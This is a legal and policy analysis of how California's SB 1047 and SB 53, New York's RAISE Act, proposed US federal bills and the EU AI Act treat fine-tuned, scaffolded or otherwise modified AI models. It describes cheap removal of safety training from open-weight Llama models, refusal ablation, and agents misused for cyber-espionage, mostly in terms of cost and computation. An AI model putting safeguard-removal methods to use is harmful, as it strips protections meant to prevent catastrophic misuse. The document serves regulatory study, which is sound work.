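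### How the bill changed between March and August

The version of 20 March covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models likely to perform as well. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), developers would have had to decide before training whether they could rule out any "hazardous capability", meaning the ability to make certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to bring it out. Developers would therefore have had to consider what a skilled outsider could make their model do, which OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss a year later.

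The committee expected that most developers could not rule out such capabilities in advance. Those developers could still train the model, but only with protections in place, including a way to shut down every copy and derivative. A derivative was, roughly, a copy of the model, whether or not someone had changed it. The original developer had to withhold a model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use it or a derivative to cause a disaster. It also had to impose reasonable requirements on people who made derivatives. The original developer kept this responsibility no matter how much someone else fine-tuned the model.

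Under the bill as it stood in early June, a copy stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the computation used to train the original. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed replacing the percentage with a fixed 3×10^25 operations, at which point the modifier would become responsible. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the two limits are close, and both are near the one-third share that the EU later chose. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, 25 per cent would be 2.5×10^26, more than eight times the fixed limit. The change would therefore have made modifiers of larger models responsible after less fine-tuning.

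The committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model would stay safe after so much fine-tuning by others. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples. The committee put those examples at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of the original training data. It kept the limit but proposed letting a state regulator revise it from 2027 as evidence came in.

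The same amendments closed a loophole for original developers by making them responsible for both models and derivatives. The earlier text exempted derivatives from most requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy.

The final version added a cost test, so a modifier became responsible only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. This made no difference at the prices of the time. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 3×10^25 cost about $30 million, well above the new minimum. But the regulator could later lower the number of operations, not the dollar amount. It could therefore never have made a modifier responsible for a $5 million project, even with strong evidence that cheap fine-tuning was dangerous.

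### What the final bill covered

Summaries of the bill disagree about which modified models it covered. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" until 2027 as either of these:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million

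Anyone who did either kind of training was a "developer" and had the full set of duties. A "covered model derivative" was a copy of a covered model that fitted one of four descriptions:

1. Nobody had modified it.
2. Someone had modified it after training by means other than fine-tuning.
3. Someone had fine-tuned it with no more than 3×10^25 operations, at a computing cost above $10 million.
4. Someone had combined it with other software.

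The third description is odd because it leaves out all fine-tuning that costs $10 million or less. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to a late version of the bill, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which is probably what the legislature meant. The June text had no dollar figure here. The legislature most likely made a drafting error when it added the $10 million test to both definitions.

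The fourth description covered scaffolds. An agent also fitted the second, since the bill's list of post-training modifications included giving a model tools or data and building it into other software. The list also included removing safeguards, so the bill covered changes that make a model less safe as well as those that make it more capable.

Some of the original developer's duties extended to derivatives in other people's hands, while others applied only to those it still controlled.

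| Duty of the original developer | Derivatives it applied to |
|---|---|
| Test whether they pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |
| Take reasonable care to install safeguards against critical harm | All |
| Take reasonable care, as far as possible, that harm can be traced to the model responsible | All |
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those the developer controls |
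| Be able to shut them down | Those the developer controls |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Those the developer controls |

The developer also had to withhold a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, which meant a disaster such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The login thefts and espionage that Anthropic has reported would probably not have qualified. The state could seek a penalty if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million, in addition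 to any damages.

### A $500 fine-tune, a $12 million fine-tune and an agent

Under SB 1047, a person who downloaded a covered model and spent $500 fine-tuning it until it stopped refusing harmful requests would not have counted as a developer. That person would have had no duties under the bill, though ordinary criminal and negligence law would still have applied. The same would have been true of a hospital that spent $500 training the model on discharge summaries, because the bill's rules did not depend on a modification's purpose. No covered model existed in June 2024, when the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the required computation.

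On a literal reading, the altered model was not a derivative either, because the fine-tuning cost too little. Removing the same refusals by refusal ablation would have created a derivative, because that method is not fine-tuning. There is no good reason to treat the two methods differently. The person who fine-tuned the model might still have created a derivative by running it inside a chat program, because the bill didn't define "combined with other software".

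The gap might not have mattered much in practice. The original developer had to explain in writing how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modification, which included fine-tuning at any price. It also couldn't release the original model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would materially enable a critical harm. A court could well have decided that a model posed such a risk if it needed only $500 of further training to help with a bioweapon.

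The outcome for a $12 million fine-tune depended on the price of computing. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, the modifier gets:

$12 million ÷ $100 million × 10^26 = 1.2×10^25 operations

The $12 million modification is above the cost limit but below the limit on operations. The result would have been a derivative, for which the original developer would have remained responsible, and the modifier would have had no duties. If the price had fallen to $40 million for 10^26 operations, the same $12 million would have bought 3×10^25, and the modifier would have become the developer of a new covered model. It would then have had to write its own safety protocol before training, run its own tests and have an outside audit every year.

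At still lower prices, even very large fine-tunes would have met neither definition. Once 10^26 operations cost less than about $33 million, someone could fine-tune a model with more than 3×10^25 operations for under $10 million. That fine-tuning would have cost too little for the result to be a covered model or to fit the third description of a derivative. The regulator could not have closed this gap because it had no power to change the dollar amounts.

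In the last case, a security company builds an agent by connecting an unmodified covered model to tools for finding and exploiting software flaws. The bill treated the agent as a derivative but gave the company no duties, however much the scaffold added, because only training could make someone a developer. The original developer had to take reasonable care that such agents did not cause a critical harm, which would have been much harder with open weights than with a hosted model.

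This duty did not cover harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause that harm. The exemption would apply to a case like the trade-records test, where the software could do nearly all the work without a model. It would not have covered cases where both the model and the software mattered, such as the espionage campaign that combined Claude with a custom scaffold. In such cases, the bill gave the original developer all the preventive duties and the scaffold's builder none.

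### Answering for strangers' changes

Business groups objected most strongly to this responsibility for other people's modifications. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, argued that developers might be liable for uses they had no control over, and that this would discourage them from releasing open models. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained to the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm by third parties.

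The legislature addressed part of this objection. The June amendments limited the shutdown duty to derivatives under the developer's control, so developers did not have to be able to shut down a model on an outsider's computer. In June, the bill required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk. The final bill required only reasonable care, which was an easier standard to meet.

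The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that reasonable care, an old standard in negligence law, means the care a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, and that people who fail to take it can already be liable for foreseeable harm. A developer that had tested its model thoroughly would not have broken this duty just because a stranger later found an ingenious way to misuse it. A court judging a developer's care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own actions had not materially enabled.

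This is a good answer to the claim that developers would have been liable for anything a stranger did, but it is less reassuring for a company that wants to release the weights of a very capable model. By 2024, researchers had removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200, so no developer could call that modification unforeseeable. If a model's weights contained seriously dangerous knowledge, reasonable care might have required filtering the training data or keeping the weights private. The bill could therefore have prevented some open releases, but only where a disaster was a real possibility.

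Even careful developers would have faced some uncertainty, because the bill did not specify how much fine-tuning their tests had to include or what level of risk was unreasonable. Companies would have had to rely on state guidance and each other's practice until courts had decided some cases. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights, which it cannot undo, has good reason to want a clearer rule.

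The Chamber of Commerce's alternative also has weaknesses. Someone who uses a modified model to kill many people should be punished, but probably could not compensate the victims, and the prospect of a lawsuit will not deter a terrorist. A rule about intent also does not cover a business that accidentally makes a model hostile by fine-tuning it on bad data.

The bill would also have voided any contract term that transferred a developer's liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A developer's licence could still have forbidden dangerous modifications, but the developer would have remained liable for its own failure to take care.

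### Why the governor vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by the cost and scale of their training. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

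Newsom's point about smaller models applies well to modified ones. Toolformer, for example, had already beaten the much larger GPT-3 on several tests with fine-tuning and tools. But his point supports a wider law or a different way of selecting models, and California adopted neither. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The law he signed a year after the veto still selects models by training computation, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

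### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

By mid-2025, legislators in California, New York and Michigan were proposing less demanding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that their bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly because of the dispute over SB 1047. All three bills would have made large developers publish their safety plans. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, he designed it partly to follow the expert group's recommendations and to address concerns about SB 1047.

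SB 53 has no equivalent of the covered model derivative. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents. A developer can include modification by outsiders in its assessment, but the law doesn't specifically require this. The law also doesn't prohibit developers from releasing a model that someone might modify dangerously.

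Under SB 53, the computation counted for a frontier model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning by an outsider therefore doesn't add to the company's total. The JD Supra summary says the law counts computation used to train, modify or fine-tune a model, but omits whose modifications count. If a company pre-trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then uses 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the law applies, so the company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

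SB 53 is less clear about a modifier who starts from somebody else's frontier model. If the original training run counted towards the modifier's total, a $500 fine-tune of a large open-weight model would make the modifier a frontier developer. That reading is unlikely, because the law's definition requires that the person has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. A modifier who adds 3×10^25 operations has used less than a third of that amount, so they probably aren't a frontier developer under SB 53. They would have been a developer under SB 1047 if the work cost more than $10 million.

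On this reading, SB 53 gives the modifier no duties in any of the three cases above, and it gives the original developer none that specifically concern those changes. Negligence law still applies to both, so a victim could sue, but the court would have no statutory standard for how much modification a developer should have anticipated.

New York's RAISE Act leads to much the same result. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, among other shared features, both laws use a revenue test only to define large developers and count only catastrophes that arise from a single incident. The amended act also counts computation as California's law does, so a modifier would probably have to do frontier-scale training of its own before the act applied.

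These laws are easier to comply with than SB 1047 would have been and pose little threat to open-weight releases, but largely because they leave out modified models. A developer that publishes an accurate account of its tests and then releases the weights has no further duty under either law to consider what a modifier does with them.

### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of a broader federal framework, the Great American AI Act. The bill uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and most of California's wording on modifications.

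The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so an outsider's changes do not add to the original developer's computation total. Its definition of a frontier developer is looser than California's. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model using enough computation, but doesn't clearly require the entity to have used all that computation itself. A hospital that fine-tuned a large open-weight model could argue that it isn't covered because it did only a tiny part of the training. It would probably win, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute.

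The size tests make this less of a problem for small modifiers. The bill's framework and audit duties apply only to large frontier developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, describes these as developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also face assessments by licensed outside organisations. The June discussion draft required revenue above $50 million even for the lowest category, frontier developer. The introduced bill has no revenue test for that category.

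The bill's most useful provision on modification covers the original developer's decision to allow it. The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples include enabling a new kind of fine-tuning and releasing the weights. The developer must explain in its published framework how it decides that such a change requires a disclosure. The assessment therefore comes at the right time, while the developer can still decide against giving outsiders more access. But the definition does not require the developer to fine-tune the model or try it in better scaffolds as part of the assessment.

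The bill's other definitions may also give developers some responsibility for foreseeable changes to their models. To "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to modify, copy or combine with software. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's own actions, including deployment, will materially contribute to a disaster. A developer that released weights while ignoring well-known ways to remove the model's refusals would arguably have overlooked such a risk. Like SB 1047, the bill excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

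The definitions contain no equivalent of SB 1047's "derivative", and they do not make a modifier responsible for a dangerous fine-tune or scaffold. The regulator could not easily correct this later, because it could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. It therefore could not use them to bring more modifiers under the act, even if small modifications proved dangerous. SB 1047 would at least have let its regulator lower its threshold number of operations.

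The July version would also have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and two other major proposals have appeared. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by 4 December.

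Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator could use this power to demand tests of a fine-tuned copy or refuse permission to publish the weights. But an approval requirement does not by itself settle whether a modified version needs a new approval, or who would have to apply for it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability is simple to apply when a company's own unmodified agent breaks into someone's network, but harder when a business has fine-tuned the model on faulty code and unknowingly made it hostile. The original developer and the business could each blame the other, and making "developers" liable does not resolve the dispute unless the law also specifies whether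 such a business counts as a developer.

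## The EU AI Act's rules for those who modify general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Most duties under the Act fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model or system (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The original developer of a general-purpose model is therefore its provider.

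The Act is much less clear about a model that somebody else has changed. Recital 97, in the explanatory text before the Act's articles, states that models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models" (version on artificialintelligenceact.eu). But no article specifies when the modifier becomes the provider of the new model. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, points out the same gap. On a strict reading, a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its discharge summaries might have become a provider, with the same legal status as OpenAI.

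### A third of the original training

The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

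To make the test easier to apply, the Commission added an indicative criterion. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model. For a model trained with 6×10^25 operations, the threshold is 2×10^25.

Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original developer used. If they can't reasonably find out or estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other model. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10^23 operations. The costs below assume $100 million for 10^26 operations, the estimate used earlier for frontier training.

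| Original model | Threshold for the modifier | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have used 6×10^25 operations | 2×10^25 | $20 million |
| Systemic risk, computation unknown | 3.3×10^24 | $3.3 million |
| No systemic risk, computation unknown | 3.3×10^22 | $33,000 |

A modifier who couldn't estimate the first model's training computation would face a threshold one-sixth as high. But the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, based on either the hardware used or the model's design, so few modifiers of well-documented models should need the fixed numbers.

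The Commission expects that anyone who trains a model this much will change it significantly, and that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in systemic risk. It chose a share of the original computation over a fixed amount because a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify larger models, which take more computation to train on the same data.

That argument justifies adjusting for a model's size, but the criterion also adjusts for how much data the original developer used. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. In ordinary fine-tuning the number of parameters stays the same, so it cancels out:

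modifier's share = (parameters × new data) ÷ (parameters × original data) = new data ÷ original data

In effect, therefore, a modifier meets the criterion by using more than a third as much data as the original developer. If GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, as the leaked figures suggest, a modifier would need more than 4.3 trillion. That is over 20 million times the 200,000 tokens at which the California Assembly committee estimates that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour. Training the original on twice as much data would double the threshold, even though removing its refusals would take no more data than before.

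The modifications in the experiments were far too small to meet the criterion. The Commission's hardware formula multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. Volkov removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes on one chip. With a generous 10^15 operations per second and perfect use of the chip, that gives:

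1 × 2,700 × 10^15 × 1 = 2.7×10^18 operations

This is about one twelve-thousandth of the lowest threshold in the table. Even the attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study, with a computing budget of $1 million, would probably not have become a provider. A third of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b would be about 700,000 chip-hours, or roughly $3.2 million at the price used earlier.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The criterion spares the hospital unnecessary paperwork, but it is a poor way to find dangerous modifications. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes judging modified models by changes in their behaviour instead.

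### How firm the criterion is

The underlying test is broader than the one-third computing criterion. Someone who removes the refusals of a model with dangerous biological knowledge has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly, even if doing so took very little computing. Under the guidelines, the one-third share is only "indicative" and the Commission will assess each case individually, so it could in theory treat that person as a provider.

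The European Commission would have difficulty in practice treating modifiers below the one-third computation threshold as providers. In its published questions and answers, it tells modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation. Its guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions to the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models, but allow none to the one-third criterion. A modifier who relied on these statements would have a strong defence. However, neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

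The rules for counting computation also leave out some ways of adding capability. For models with systemic risk, the count includes computation used to generate private training data, even data the modifier later discards, but excludes computation used to train a "teacher" model whose answers the modifier copies. A modifier can therefore fine-tune a weaker model on a stronger one's answers without counting most of the computation that produced the stronger model's skill.

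Another gap affects models trained with just under 10^25 operations. Suppose the original developer uses 9×10^24 operations and an outsider adds 2×10^24. The total is 1.1×10^25, enough for the Act to presume systemic risk. But the outsider has added only 22 per cent of the original computation, too little to become a provider under the criterion. The original developer isn't clearly responsible either, because the Commission counts later training as part of the same model's life only if the developer, or someone acting on its behalf, does the training. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk regardless of how much computation was used to train it, but here it would first have to decide who the provider was.

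### What a new provider has to do

A modifier who becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk has these duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to businesses that build the model into their systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it

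Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification. The Commission therefore requires the modifier to document only its own changes, and to cover only its own data in the copyright policy and the training-data summary. A modifier who releases the new model under a free and open-source licence is generally exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but must still provide the policy and the summary.

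None of these duties requires the modifier to check whether the model has become dangerous. If someone spent $40,000 fine-tuning a small model and accidentally made it hostile, they could comply fully by describing the training and listing the data.

The duties are much heavier if the original model carries systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified version does too. The new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The guidelines explain how recital 109 narrows the documentation and copyright duties, but they don't narrow these safety duties in the same way. A modifier could hardly test only its own change anyway, since the danger may come from new training combined with knowledge already in the weights.

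The new provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so doesn't belong in this class. But it cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe enough to be exempt, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing systemic risk. This is sensible given how easily outsiders have removed safeguards from open-weight models.

Many people who publish altered models would escape these duties even under a much lower threshold. *Recital 109* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) excludes people who develop or use models for non-professional purposes or scientific research. Many of the accounts that 10a Labs found had published only one such model and probably belong to hobbyists. A criminal who alters a model for private use doesn't put it on the market, so the Act's rules for providers don't apply, though other laws may.

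A business can have provider duties without selling its model. The Commission also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others, or that affect people's rights. A hospital's use of a model to write discharge summaries could well meet this description, but the hospital would have provider duties only if it also passed the one-third threshold. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper written with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, points out that "essential" is hard to define. A model used in a back office may gradually become necessary to a service for customers.

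### Who modifies a model that the developer hosts

When a hospital fine-tunes a model through a developer's hosted service, it isn't obvious whether the hospital or the developer has modified the model. A footnote in the guidelines leaves this to case-by-case assessment but adds that control of the weights may be an important factor.

This points to the original developer. If the developer counts as having made the change, the fine-tuned version is still part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer's existing duties still cover it. For a model with systemic risk, those duties include continuous risk assessment. A developer that offered fine-tuning without checking how it affected the model's refusals would then be neglecting a risk in its own model.

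Giving the duty to the developer makes sense because the hospital cannot see most of the safeguards it might damage. But the footnote doesn't settle who counts as the modifier when a cloud company fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model for a customer. The cloud company has the weights, the customer supplies the data, and the original developer may not know about either of them. The cloud company would seem to be the modifier because it controls the weights, but the customer might be the only one who knows what the model is for.

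### Scaffolds and the rules for AI systems

Building a scaffold takes no training computation, so a scaffold can never meet the one-third criterion. The Commission instead treats a business that builds a model into a product as the possible provider of an AI system. The business's duties then depend mainly on what the system is for. The Act bans some uses, requires openness about others, such as chatbots, and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that the Act would impose no duties for 85 per cent of AI systems, according to the Commission's information service, the AI Act Service Desk.

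High-risk systems include those used for certain purposes in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. They also include AI in some products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. They must also complete a conformity assessment, which formally demonstrates that the system meets the requirements.

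The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways in which somebody else can become the provider of a high-risk system:

1. They put their own name or trademark on an existing high-risk system.
2. They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
3. They change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

CERRE illustrates the third with a company that turns a general assistant into a recruiting tool. Its software sends the assistant a job description, CVs and a prepared prompt, and the assistant returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Nobody has changed the weights, and the scaffold is very simple. But sorting CVs for recruitment is one of the high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

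The supplier of the original assistant is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since an amendment in July 2026, this help expressly includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Modifiers often lack these, so the amendment could considerably improve their tests. A supplier can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

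However, a supplier may not be able to rely on a line in its terms of service to exclude high-risk uses. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, if a supplier presents a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A general assistant marketed for every office task might therefore be high-risk from the start. In that case, the recruiting company would not have changed the assistant's purpose, and the supplier itself could have the duties of a high-risk provider.

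Less deliberate uses are harder to classify. Suppose a company gives all its staff the same assistant, and HR staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates but still rank them by hand. CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company a provider of a high-risk system. If it does, many ordinary employers would need a conformity assessment, but if it doesn't, a company could avoid the rules by never formally calling its assistant a recruiting tool.

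### When a scaffold adds agent abilities

Adding tools and planning to a general assistant makes it more capable without necessarily changing its stated purpose. An agent connected to a company's files and email might compare job applicants as one step in a broader task, although nobody set it up for recruitment. CERRE argues that Article 25 fits this case poorly because it assumes that a person decides what the system is for. The assistant's supplier, the scaffold's builder and the employer could each say they made no such decision.

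The rule on substantial modification applies only to systems that are already high-risk, so it doesn't solve this problem. The definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers a change that the provider's first conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. A general assistant has usually had no conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare the new version with.

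A new scaffold could count as a substantial modification if the system is already high-risk. CERRE lists agent scaffolds, additional tools and changes to filters among the changes that guidance should consider. It also notes that changes foreseen in the first assessment don't count as substantial, so providers can influence the result by describing more future changes there. But CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. This concern is reasonable, but leaving out routine updates would also benefit the technology companies that supported CERRE's work.

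The Act's eight high-risk areas do not include hacking, so a security firm that builds an agent to find and exploit software flaws would generally not become a high-risk provider, however much its scaffold improved the model. If the firm released the agent under a free and open-source licence, the Act would mostly not apply to the agent. The CV sorter, by contrast, could need a full conformity assessment even though it adds almost no capability.

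It makes sense to treat the CV sorter strictly because the high-risk rules protect people from unfair or unsafe decisions, and such decisions depend on how somebody uses a system. But the same rules are of little use against an attacker who gives a general model better tools, so the Act relies on the original developer to prepare for that.

### What original developers have to foresee

The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm that can spread through the businesses and people who use a model. The Commission defends the one-third criterion on the grounds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications. This suggests that the original developer is responsible for smaller ones, since it can presumably be expected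 to foresee at least some of their effects. SB 1047 would likewise have left the original developer responsible for inexpensive fine-tuning.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting this general duty. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, developers should consider how they release a model, what tools it can use, how independently it can act, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails.

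The Code also asks for strong elicitation in tests, using methods such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds. Testers should at least match the skill of likely misusers, and should use scaffolds and tools similar to those they expect others to use with the model. A developer that tested an open-weight model only with its refusals intact, or only in a minimal scaffold, would have trouble meeting this standard. The standard is more specific than anything in California's SB 53.

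Under the Code, developers should also use safeguards that are robust against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how they release the model. No known safeguard for open weights reliably withstands someone determined to remove it, so the developer of an open-weight model has to show that the risk would be acceptable even without the safeguards, or else limit the release.

The AI Act Service Desk says that risk management must cover a model's autonomous abilities and its use in agents, and that autonomy and access to tools can be decisive when the Commission considers designating a model as having systemic risk. It also calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary.

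Continuous assessment should catch dangerous scaffolds that appear after a model's release, though only the developer of a hosted model can then restrict access. These duties also apply only to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a smaller model doesn't have to test what a modifier could make it do.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safety measures or a recall, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to companies anywhere in the world that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

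A smaller company that modifies a model heavily enough to become a provider could be fined up to €15 million, even if that is more than 3 per cent of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent would be €6 million. A recall of an open-weight model could stop only official downloads.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, describes the requests as a change from a very cooperative approach during the first year. The office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on general-purpose models. These could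 help the office learn about modified models, since a business may notice a fault that the original developer has never seen.

The rules for high-risk systems will apply much later. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates.

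| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The high-risk rules therefore do not apply to the company with the recruiting tool until December 2027. Only one of the standards it might use, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

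In June 2026, CERRE reported that the AI Office was also still preparing guidance on substantial modification and on how suppliers and modifiers should share responsibility. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers only whether a system is high-risk and leaves providers' duties to later guidelines.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models expressly exclude liability law, so a modifier who falls below the one-third threshold could still be liable for damage. Even if guidance under the Act were complete, a court would have to use other laws to decide who compensates a victim.

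## Proposals for dividing responsibility between developers and modifiers

Volkov's faster method removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 30 minutes on one GPU. At a generous 10^15 operations per second, that took at most 1.8×10^18 operations. Under the European Commission's criterion, someone who modifies a model with systemic risk, and cannot find out how much computation its developer used, becomes a provider at 3.3×10^24 operations, about 1.8 million times as many as Volkov used. SB 1047 would have made a modifier responsible at 3×10^25, about 17 million times as many. Frontier models are larger than Llama 3, but even if removing their refusals took a hundred times as much computation, the total would be less than one ten-thousandth of the EU figure.

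Legislators could not fix this by lowering the number. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the same Llama model on 5,000 discharge records of 2,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the hospital uses:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 10 million tokens = 4.2×10^18 operations

This is more than twice the computation Volkov used to remove the refusals. Any threshold low enough to cover his modification would also cover the hospital's and those of most other businesses that fine-tune a large model. It would still not cover refusal ablation, which involves no training.

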